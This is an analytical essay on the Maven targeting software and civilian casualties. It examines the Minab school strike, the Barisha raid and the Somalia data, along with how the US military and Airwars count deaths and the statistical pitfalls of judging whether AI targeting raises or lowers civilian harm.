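The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions in September. According to Torpey, the mission concluded that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the building was a military target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. Torpey describes the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as calling it "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which is a different offence.

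Just Security's March analysis called a war crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody involved seemed to have known that the building was a school. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic, since that requires only culpable neglect of a known duty. It also said that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' actions without evidence that someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified.

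CNN's later report that warnings were ignored weakens this argument but does not refute it. The warnings apparently concerned the age of the intelligence, not this building. A commander who ignores them knows that some targets may be wrong, but not which ones. The UN mission seems to have considered that knowledge sufficient, since it described the United States as aware of a substantial risk and acting recklessly.

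The mission's finding is about what people should have verified, and it would stand even if Maven had worked as its makers intended. It is therefore poor evidence that the software is either good or bad.

### Palantir's response

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven.

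This may well be correct as a description of the contract. A company that supplies a database program doesn't usually answer for what its customers type into it. The argument is less convincing for a product that also recommends and ranks targets, because how highly a building should rank depends partly on the age of the evidence. If the Pentagon never asked for a feature that takes age into account, the people who wrote the requirements share the blame. If Palantir's staff or training material gave users the impression that Maven had such a feature, the company does too. The public record doesn't show whether either of these happened.

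After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to a person familiar with the work, they "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed" and have already caught some anomalies. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's new focus on civilian protection, ahead of an expected challenge in a divided Washington. Palantir therefore has a commercial reason to promote these tools, though they could still be good.

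"Some anomalies" is hard to evaluate without knowing how many targets the tools examined, how many of their warnings were justified and how many bad targets they missed. A useful test would be to run the tools on the target list as it stood on 27 February, with only the information available that day. The school would be a weak test case, because the developers know about it and could have designed the tools to catch it. Auditors would need other outdated entries that the developers had never seen.

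The number of false warnings matters too. Suppose 20 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and a tool flags 18 of them along with 400 correct ones. It has caught 90 percent of the errors, but only about one warning in 23 is justified, and staff in a hurry may start to dismiss them all. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed justified warnings. Another warning might not have changed their minds unless the software also blocked approval until someone had checked the target.

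The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. This would probably have flagged the school and would cost very little. But an enemy could exploit it by listing a missile depot as a school, so a match should prompt a human check rather than automatic removal from the target list.

### Data error, human error or AI error

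Suppose a database is right about 980 of 1,000 sites and wrong about 20. A program retrieves every entry correctly, then ranks and recommends the sites. Testers who use the database as their ground truth will find the program 100 percent accurate, while testers who have the sites inspected will find it 98 percent accurate. The program's record can therefore omit the 20 wrong sites if someone classifies them as data errors, however many people die there.

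At Minab, each of the usual labels describes something that apparently went wrong, and each would assign the deaths to a different organisation's record.

| Label | What went wrong | Who answers for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | The entry was years out of date | The DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff | A connected, current database |
| Human error | Reviewers and commanders did not verify the target | CENTCOM | More time, more staff, stricter rules |
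| AI error | Maven recommended the site without a warning | Palantir and the Maven programme | Checks within the software |

These labels can all apply at once. The strike would probably not have happened if the entry had been current, if commanders had acted on the alerts, or if Maven had held back old entries until someone checked them. Choosing one of these failures as the cause is partly a decision about who should change, and all the organisations involved have an interest in that decision.

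The argument for calling the Minab strike a data error is that the same thing has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade and mistakenly identified the Chinese embassy as the target. The American strike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", an explanation that would also fit Minab well.

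The case for blaming the software as well is that it may have made an old entry look like a new finding. Just Security suggests that Maven, or a similar tool, may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike package with a false air of analytical confidence. Suppose the recommendation depended only on what was in the entry. Then

P(military | entry and recommendation) = P(military | entry).

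The recommendation adds no evidence, and anyone whose confidence rose on seeing it was counting the same evidence twice. Designers can make this human mistake more or less likely. Users can judge the recommendation's value much better if the screen displays "last verified 2013" beside it than if it shows only a rank and a set of coordinates.

The choice of label would also distort any comparison between people and machines, such as the one in Senator Slotkin's bill. If investigators count a wrong database entry against the analyst who accepts it but not against the program that passes it on, the program will seem better even when both make the same recommendations.

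A fairer method would count the strike against every part of the process that was supposed to catch the error. Some strikes would then be counted more than once, so adding the counts together would overstate the number of mistaken strikes. The method requires a written statement, made before the strike, of what each part was supposed to catch. Otherwise a supplier can say afterwards that checking the data was never its job, even if users say they thought it was.

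### The vehicle at Barisha

At Minab, Maven reportedly failed to correct an old mistake. In a 2019 case, it reportedly detected something real that people had missed.

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for The Intercept and Airwars, describes an attack about 300 metres away on a man named Barakat and two friends, who were on their way home after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and the people watching missed the men's vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

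Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers who had bought coffee on the road and were having fun. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. If testers had scored the video from Barisha, they would rightly have added one correct detection to Maven's total. A vision model can recognise a vehicle but cannot determine whether the men inside are farm workers or fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi.

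If Barakat's account is true, the detection was a failure as part of a decision to attack. On Shabibi's account, the three men might well have driven past unnoticed without Maven. If so, the correct detection helped cause their deaths, along with the commander's judgement about who they were. If they had been armed fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives, and officers would probably now cite it in the system's favour.

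Better detection can increase civilian harm even when nobody becomes more careless. In an invented example, 20 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids. Human observers notice eight, and commanders mistake a quarter of those for threats, so they attack two. With software, the observers notice 16. If commanders still misjudge a quarter, they attack four. The observers would also notice more vehicles that are dangerous, so the software could still be worth having. But its benefit depends on whether commanders have enough time and information to judge what it detects, and during a raid they may have little of either.

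Whether the Barisha detection counts as a success depends on who the men were, and the military has officially decided that question in its own favour. Because it rejected the claim of civilian deaths, an evaluation based on its records would include a correct detection and a strike on a vehicle, but no civilian deaths.

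## How civilian deaths are counted

The US military rejected the Barisha survivor's claim that he and his friends were civilians. It decides such claims through a civilian casualty assessment, its own procedure for establishing whether a strike harmed civilians. Outside groups such as Airwars document deaths incident by incident, a practice called casualty recording. The two methods can give very different totals for the same campaign, so the choice between them affects how well a targeting system appears to have performed.

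### How the US military assesses a claim

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, describes the procedure. Each major command should have a civilian harm assessment cell, an office that collects reports from aircrews, ground troops, journalists, aid groups, local officials and social media. A usable report gives the date, time and place, and some indication that an American operation may have hurt someone or damaged something. If any of this is missing, the cell should try to get it from whoever sent the report.

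The cell then looks for American operations near that place and time. If it finds none, it can recommend closing the case. A resident may remember the wrong hour or give the nearest village as the location, and a narrow search would then miss the strike. The rules call for "appropriately sized" windows of place and time, but the annual report doesn't give their size.

If there is a match, a unit that had no direct part in the strike examines it. Its staff can use planning records, surveillance video, intelligence, news reports, and accounts from witnesses and outside groups. They decide whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation killed or injured civilians. People often call the two outcomes "credible" and "not credible", although the annual report doesn't use those labels. A commander approves the finding or sends it back, and new evidence can reopen a case.

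"More likely than not" suggests a probability above one half, but the Pentagon's explanation is more generous to claimants. A claim passes if there is reason to believe that a strike harmed civilians and no stronger reason to doubt it. One detailed report should therefore be enough if there is no evidence against it. In practice there may be contrary evidence, such as a video in which nobody enters the building before the bomb falls.

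Even a fair threshold can give a misleading total. Suppose the military receives 100 unrelated reports, and each has a 40 percent chance of being true. About 40 of the reported incidents happened, but none of the reports meets the threshold, so the count is zero. If each report had a 60 percent chance, all 100 would meet it and the count would be about 40 too high. Undercounting is probably the more common error where the military knows little about what happened on the ground.

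The total also depends on who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon excludes people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. Its figure for 2025 leaves out all deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, describes the targets of its strikes as "narco-terrorists" and found no civilian casualties in its region. A recorder who considered the boat crews civilians could report a much higher number from the same deaths.

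### The Pentagon's count for Yemen

The Pentagon concluded that American operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. Nobody from the units involved visited the sites or interviewed witnesses, because the areas were contested. Staff relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources.

The figure of 153 deaths may be wrong. For a strike near Saada, the annual report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The total uses the table's death count. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132 people.

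Airwars found reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the same campaign, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). That is 71 more than the Pentagon's figure, but the two don't necessarily disagree about what happened, because in February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen that outside groups had reported. Its total will rise if it accepts some of them.

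Assessing civilian deaths can take years. In 2025 US Africa Command reassessed an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, in which it had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, staff re-examined the footage with new methods, did more interviews, and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. Earlier reviews of the same footage had presumably missed him or misjudged who he was.

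### How Airwars records a strike

Airwars has no access to American strike records, so its researchers start from what people near the strike have published. The group's record of the Minab school strike lists 225 sources, many of them Iranian news sites and social media posts. The researchers archive each source and translate it if necessary. They use photographs, video and satellite images to find the exact location of the strike, and weapons experts identify munition fragments if there are pictures of them.

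They then compile a list of the dead by name, with ages and family relationships. This helps prevent double counting, since the same boy may appear by name in one report and only as "the brother of an injured girl" in another. At Minab, Airwars at first recorded the brother and cousin of an injured girl called Hoda as unnamed victims, then realised that both boys were already on its list.

Airwars publishes a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths for each incident. At Minab, people whom the researchers could not reliably identify count only towards the maximum. The researchers also leave names that come from a government official out of the minimum until they find those names in an independent source.

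Airwars grades the strength of the evidence separately. For Minab, it rates the evidence of civilian harm as "fair" and American responsibility for the strike as "likely". It would change "likely" to "declared" if the US government or military officially accepted responsibility. The "fair" grade also reflects the lack of an official statement, so it shouldn't be read as doubt about whether the children died.

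### The death toll at Minab

The reported toll changed many times.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February, within hours | Iranian state broadcaster | 40 |
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 students |
| 28 February, end of the day | Hospital doctors | At least 108 |
| 1 March | Iranian education ministry | 149 students |
| By 4 March | Iranian state media | 168 |
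| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156 |
| By 1 July | Airwars | 157 to 168 |

Other early figures ranged from 165 to more than 175. The count rose on the first day because rescuers were still digging. It probably fell later because of the condition of the bodies, since staff who have only fragments can easily count one person twice. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many needed DNA tests.

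Outsiders could check very little at this stage. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed a list of 57 names from the local governor's office and found 25 more on caskets, body bags, funeral material and a list from Iran's gymnastics federation. That made 82 names, about half the official toll. Aerial pictures showed at least 100 new graves at a nearby cemetery, but the researchers could not confirm that all were for victims of the strike. They had no safe way to speak to witnesses or relatives, and Iran had shut down the internet.

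By then, the Iranian government had turned 168 into a symbol. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the government's team in the ceasefire talks called itself "Minab 168" and that the national football team arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins. This is some reason to believe the prosecutor's lower figure, because an official who wanted to help the campaign would be unlikely to reduce the number.

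The prosecutor's count of 156 deaths consisted of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* (2026) gives the same breakdown without the fetus, for a total of 155.

Airwars' minimum of 157 is nearly the same as the prosecutor's figure, but the two lists differ. The prosecutor counted 35 adults, while Airwars counts 34 because it could not find the driver's name. Airwars also counts 123 children, three more than the prosecutor's 120 students, even though it leaves out two of those students for lack of an independent source. At least five of its 123 entries must therefore be children the prosecutor missed, names the researchers didn't match, or duplicates. The list contains at least two pairs of nearly identical names. If either pair refers to the same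 child, the true minimum is slightly lower.

An older passage in the same record still gives a minimum of 152, including 117 children. At that stage, the researchers had found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 victims, and the passage ends with a note that Airwars will update the number. The Associated Press was already reporting 157 on 1 July, so the researchers had found more names by then. They seem to have revised the totals and the list of victims but not this passage.

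The counts by a prosecutor with access to the bodies and a London group using online sources differ by only one or two deaths in more than 150. The US military has not officially accepted any of these deaths.

### Central Command and the other 38 incidents

On 14 May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 American strikes on Iran. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about reports of damage to 22 schools and several hospitals. "There's no way we can corroborate that," Cooper replied, according to The Intercept.

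Five days later he gave the House a much firmer answer. He and his staff had spent the weekend looking into 39 incidents that The New York Times had documented at schools and healthcare sites. He said that only the Minab incident matched an American strike and that the other 38 "did not have a US munition nexus at all". He called this the result of a "comprehensive assessment".

Cooper may be right about many of the 39 incidents, perhaps all. Israel was bombing Iran at the same time, and a complete log of American strikes is much better evidence of who dropped a bomb than anything an outside group has. But a weekend leaves little time to do more than search the log. One team working around the clock for 48 hours, taking the incidents one at a time, would have had about 74 minutes for each. Central Command doesn't appear to have published the records it checked or how far from each site it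 looked.

The distance matters in one of the 38 cases. On the first day of the war, an 11-year-old boy named Mahyar Zangeneh died in his schoolyard in Abyek. The Airwars (2026) record cites a New York Times analysis of security video and satellite images, which found that the likely target was a communications tower less than 400 feet (about 120 metres) away. Some reports blamed the blast wave, and others said that a pole from the tower flew into the yard and hit him. Airwars lists both the American and the Israeli military as suspects. A search for American strikes on the school would find nothing even if the United States had destroyed the tower, but a search of the surrounding area would show whether it had. Cooper's phrase suggests that his staff did the wider search, but he didn't say so.

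The Intercept reported in May that Airwars had documented more than 300 incidents of civilian casualties in Iran. That count covers the whole war, not only American strikes, so it cannot be compared directly with Cooper's count of one. If American strikes caused only a tenth of the incidents, there would be about 30 in 13,600 strikes, or about one in 450. Cooper's figure implies one in 13,600.

### What each method misses

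A drone's camera can show people in the street and people who enter a house while it is recording, but not a family that was already indoors when the drone arrived. After the strike, rubble may hide their bodies too. Investigators could learn about them by visiting the site or talking to neighbours, but in Yemen they did neither. If investigators use the same video to judge who was a fighter, they may also repeat the planners' mistake.

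Casualty recorders depend on people who are able and willing to talk. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98 percent on the first day of the war, according to Human Rights Watch, and the Associated Press reports that the Minab families feared punishment for speaking out. Recorders are also more likely to miss a strike on an isolated house, which may kill everyone who would have reported it, than a strike on a school in a town, which leaves hundreds of witnesses.

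Recorders can also count too many people. They often can't tell which of two air forces dropped a bomb, and relatives or armed groups may hide that a dead man was a fighter. Governments and their supporters have reasons to exaggerate. Airwars noted that Iranian outlets had published apparently AI-generated pictures of some Minab victims. Those children were real, but people could use the same technology to invent victims, which makes independent sources for each name more important.

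The military's count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A recorder's minimum is usually too low as well, but mistakes about who was a civilian or who dropped the bomb can raise it.

Someone who had both lists could estimate how many incidents neither side had found. If the military confirms *a* incidents, outsiders record *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then

total incidents ≈ *ab* / *m*.

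Suppose the military confirms 40 incidents and outsiders record 100, with 30 on both lists. The outsiders found 30 of the military's 40, or 75 percent. If they also found 75 percent of all incidents, the total is about 133. The two lists together contain 110 different incidents, so about 23 are missing from both.

This estimate assumes that every listed incident is real and that the lists are independent. They aren't independent, because the military takes reports from groups like Airwars and both sides hear more easily about large strikes in cities. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would still be more informative than either list alone, but calculating it would require the military to publish the date and place of every incident it confirms, including those from Iran.

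### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme since 2025

The Pentagon had begun to fix some of these problems. In August 2022 it adopted an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes measures such as mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack. The plan also called for common rules for post-strike assessments and a shared database of civilian harm. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 positions, according to the Stimson Center (2024).

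In February 2025, early in President Trump's second term, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's main office. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the cuts went ahead. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the programme's steering committee had stopped meeting, many staff had left or moved to other work, and the Army had stopped paying for the database a few months before its planned launch in October 2025.

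The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and might not be complying with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires. The cuts contributed, but the programme had also struggled with slow hiring and poor oversight from the start, although seven objectives were mostly complete in February 2025. The Joint Staff disputed parts of the report and said the military still met its legal obligations. Wes Bryant, who used to run harm assessments at the center, told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down how deliberately officials had dismantled the programme.

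The center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The report describes this as a reduction of about two thirds, but 31 out of 40 is more than three quarters. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center still had nine staff in July 2026, and that officials said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

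In at least one region, the cuts or earlier neglect have affected the first step of an assessment, which is receiving evidence. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command its evidence of civilian casualties. According to The Intercept, the command had no way to receive it, and the Pentagon told Airwars to send it to the center.

The remaining staff have turned partly to AI. The center built a map layer for Maven that shows where civilians and civilian sites are, and a prototype assistant that helps staff analyse this information. In the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 percent. This could be very useful to a team that has lost most of its people, but it is another measure of speed. The center's report gives no figure for how often the validated information was right.

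In July, Rose (2026) reported in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* that members of Congress thought the Pentagon might be breaking the law. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash could lead to the programme being partly restored.

### How a missed death improves an AI system's record

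When nobody finds civilian harm from a strike, the military's records show none. An evaluator who uses those records as ground truth will count the recommendation behind the strike as correct, and developers who use them as training data will train the system to look for similar targets. If the military records a baker's truck as a destroyed military vehicle, the system learns that trucks like it are good targets.

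It isn't public whether Maven's developers use strike records in this way. A study that the center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, supported the idea and recommended using the results of harm assessments in planning and targeting. This would help the military avoid repeating its mistakes, but only if the assessments find most of them.

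If *e* is the true share of strikes on mistaken civilian targets, and *d* is the share of those mistakes that the military discovers, then

measured error rate = *d* × *e*.

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them are civilian, and the military strikes them all. If assessments uncover ten of the 100 mistakes, the measured error rate is 1 percent instead of 10 percent. If the Pentagon then cuts its investigators and they uncover only five, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent and the system appears to have improved, although neither it nor the strikes have changed.

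Assessments also miss some kinds of errors more often than others. In another invented example, a system recommends strikes on 500 vehicles in the open and 500 buildings, and 50 of each are civilian. Video reveals 40 of the 50 mistaken strikes on vehicles but only five of the 50 on buildings, because the victims were indoors. The measured error rate is 8 percent for vehicles and 1 percent for buildings. A commander who trusted these figures would demand more checks on vehicles and fewer on buildings, where most of the undiscovered mistakes are.

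A useful record would state separately whether the target was military and whether civilians died, because neither fact can be inferred from the other. It would also distinguish strikes that investigators examined and found had harmed no civilians from strikes that nobody examined. An evaluator can use the first group as evidence, with some allowance for mistakes, but has to treat the second as unknown. The 15 open cases in Yemen also count as unknown until Central Command finishes its assessments.

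## Whether civilian harm changed when AI was introduced

If targeting software makes war safer or more dangerous for civilians, the effect should eventually appear in counts of the dead. The obvious way to look for it is to compare a period before a military adopted the software with a period afterwards. But other things change during a war too:

change in recorded deaths = effect of the AI + effect of everything else that changed.

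Comparing civilian harm before and after AI was introduced gives only the total change. If commanders get new software and looser rules in the same year, the death count can't be used to separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Only one such comparison for Maven appears to be public. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article that described the Barisha raid, examines Somalia, where the United States had carried out raids and drone strikes for over a decade, mostly against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Manson reports that Maven's vision models arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed.

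*Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, gives Airwars' counts. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Two years up to December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
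| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this wide roughly a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 600 strikes in each period.

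### What else changed in Somalia

The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed in strikes there. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even without Maven.

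The rules had already changed once during the earlier period, so the "before" figures mix strikes made under different rules. According to a 2016 report cited by The War Horse, the Obama administration had authorised strikes to protect American and African troops. The military no longer had to show that a target posed an immediate threat to an American, though it still had to confirm the target's identity.

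They also combine a slow year with a much busier one. The War Horse, which also uses Airwars data, reports 19 strikes for 2016. If the two counts are based on the same definition of a strike, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes fell outside 2016, nearly all of them presumably in 2017. In that case, the pace more than doubled before Maven arrived, which is good evidence that something else drove the increase. The pace rose again afterwards, to about 76 strikes a year, and Maven may have contributed to that rise.

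Simply adjusting for the number of strikes would misstate the effect of AI, because Project Maven was intended partly to find more targets and process them faster. If the software led to 50 extra strikes, the deaths in those strikes are part of its effect, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. If new orders from Washington led to the same strikes, the deaths are not Maven's effect, even though the totals are identical.

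The people who counted the deaths changed as well. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Human rights researchers were also investigating strikes more closely by then. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes an Amnesty International investigation, based on interviews with 142 survivors, that found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. If investigators found a larger share of the deaths after 2017, the recorded toll would have risen even if the true toll had not.

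American records can't correct for this. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child, both in the April 2018 strike near El Burr. A press release the next day had listed them among five dead "terrorists", according to The Intercept (2019). The strike came about four months after Maven arrived and also after the rules changed, so it fits either explanation. Whether Maven processed the video for the strike does not appear to be public.

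The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the later group contains an unknown mixture of strikes with and without it. The software may have been off for an unknown part of those two years, because the operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. Suppose only 30 of the 153 strikes used Maven, and it halved the share of those strikes that harmed civilians, from 20 percent to 10. The share for all 153 would still be 18 percent, too small a drop to detect.

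The choice of Somalia may itself have been a confounder. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. If the project introduced its software there partly because the consequences of mistakes seemed smaller, AI use and loose oversight coincided from the start. Iraq and Syria would not make a clean comparison either, because they received Maven in the same month and the fighting there was also changing. Iraq declared victory over Islamic State that December.

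### Two claims about the same numbers

The investigation's claim that documented civilian deaths rose after Maven's introduction is well supported, because the increase from 25 to 79 is large and Airwars used minimum figures for both periods. The headlines also suggest that AI caused the increase, but the article itself calls drawing significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible".

Shabibi's other claim is that there is "no evidence, as advocates claim," that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is also fair as a statement about the evidence, but the Somali figures could hardly have revealed a reduction if there had been one, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the looser rules without Maven. If 100 would have died, a toll of 79 would mean that Maven saved 21 people, but if 60 would have died, Maven could have caused 19 more deaths.

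The claim gives those who say the software protects civilians a reason to produce evidence, because they or their customers hold the records that could show it. Palantir responded to the investigation by calling Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Its statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

The best argument for such a benefit starts with how civilians die. Larry Lewis spent years analysing civilian casualties for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the government, and supported the international command in Afghanistan during the war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's study of about 2,000 incidents.

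Accidental harm to civilians has two main causes: collateral damage from an attack on a valid target, and misidentification, in which the attackers mistake civilians for the target. The American military in Afghanistan had assumed that nearly all its incidents were collateral damage, but CNA found that about half were misidentifications. A more precise bomb doesn't prevent misidentifications. It only makes the attackers more likely to hit the civilians they have mistaken for the target.

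Misidentification can happen in two ways. Soldiers may misread someone's appearance or behaviour. One helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected them of planting a bomb, then moved to get another view and saw that they were children. Soldiers may also attach correct information to the wrong person or vehicle, as when a drone follows a fighter's truck into a market and then follows a baker's truck out.

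Lewis and Ilachinski propose several narrow tools for such problems:

- An alert when the vehicle on screen may no longer be the one the crew was originally following.
- A warning when people move into the target area while the crew is concentrating on the target.
- A comparison of new images with those that staff used to estimate civilian harm, to catch signs such as extra cars outside a house.
- Recognition of the red cross, red crescent and similar symbols, which operators can miss, especially on infrared video.

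These are sensible candidates for software because each involves watching for a specific change that a tired or preoccupied person might miss. A false alarm from one of these tools usually causes a delay, which can be dangerous for troops under fire, whereas one from a program that proposes targets may lead to an attack on a civilian.

Despite these proposals, some doubt that militaries are developing AI to protect civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers optimise targeting systems for selecting and nominating targets rather than for reducing civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski largely shared that worry in 2022, when they saw no military trying to field tools to protect civilians. The map layer and assistant that the Pentagon's civilian protection center later built for Maven are at least partial exceptions.

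A tool that reduces civilian harm per strike may not reduce total harm if the military strikes more often. If half of all incidents are misidentifications and software prevents 40 percent of those, incidents per strike fall by 20 percent. A 25 percent increase in strikes then brings the total back to where it started. In Somalia, where strikes rose by 139 percent, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total constant.

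Fewer errors also wouldn't prevent every death. Inside Story's review of Manson's book points out that some attacks on civilian sites are deliberate. Commanders may knowingly accept deaths near a valid target, and a tool that reduces mistakes does not change how many they accept.

### What real operations have shown

The evidence that careful analysis reduces civilian harm is better than the evidence that AI does. Between 2006 and 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but incidents kept increasing because commanders had misunderstood the causes. After CNA began analysing incidents in 2009, the command changed its guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall.

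That is also a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness. It is somewhat stronger than the Somali one because Lewis and Ilachinski report that harm per operation also fell, where CNA could measure it. A lower tempo therefore doesn't fully explain the fall in harm. They could also connect particular changes to particular kinds of incident. But the improvement came from people studying records and rewriting orders, not from AI.

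One of their examples shows the risk of designing a safeguard by intuition. The military stopped using warning shots at checkpoints because they had killed a few civilians. Soldiers then had fewer ways to warn drivers, and civilian harm increased overall.

There is little operational evidence about AI itself. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments in which software recognised protected symbols, but an experiment can't show how many lives the software would save in war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties. Her support is notable because her organisation campaigns to reduce those casualties, but she is describing a possibility.

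Old cases can be hard to interpret too. Kahn and colleagues used the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an airliner as an example of a crew overriding a system that was right. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's system displayed the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew deferred to it despite contradictory data. Until that disagreement is resolved, the case is poor evidence about whether machines or people identify targets better.

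Crootof thinks the argument about AI distracts from the process in which AI is used. She notes that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded, which suggests that a force can avoid mistakes without becoming less effective. In her view, the same software could help in a military that investigates its mistakes and do damage in one that doesn't. This seems right, so a result from one military or period may not apply to another.

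No published study appears to compare civilian harm in real strikes with and without an AI tool. The argument that such tools reduce harm is therefore based on a well-documented problem and plausible ways software could help.

### The Israeli database and the 83 percent figure

The most quoted evidence for Gaza is a single ratio, the civilian share of deaths over the whole war. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. The database listed 47,653 Palestinians whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900.

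Gaza's health ministry put the death toll at about 53,000 at the time, without separating civilians from fighters. If the 8,900 were the only fighters killed, and the toll includes all of them, then

civilian share = 1 − 8,900 / 53,000 ≈ 83 percent.

Counting only the certain deaths raises the share to 86 percent.

The Israeli army confirmed that the database exists. In its first statement, to +972 and Local Call, it did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer. It then called the figures incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but gave no corrected numbers.

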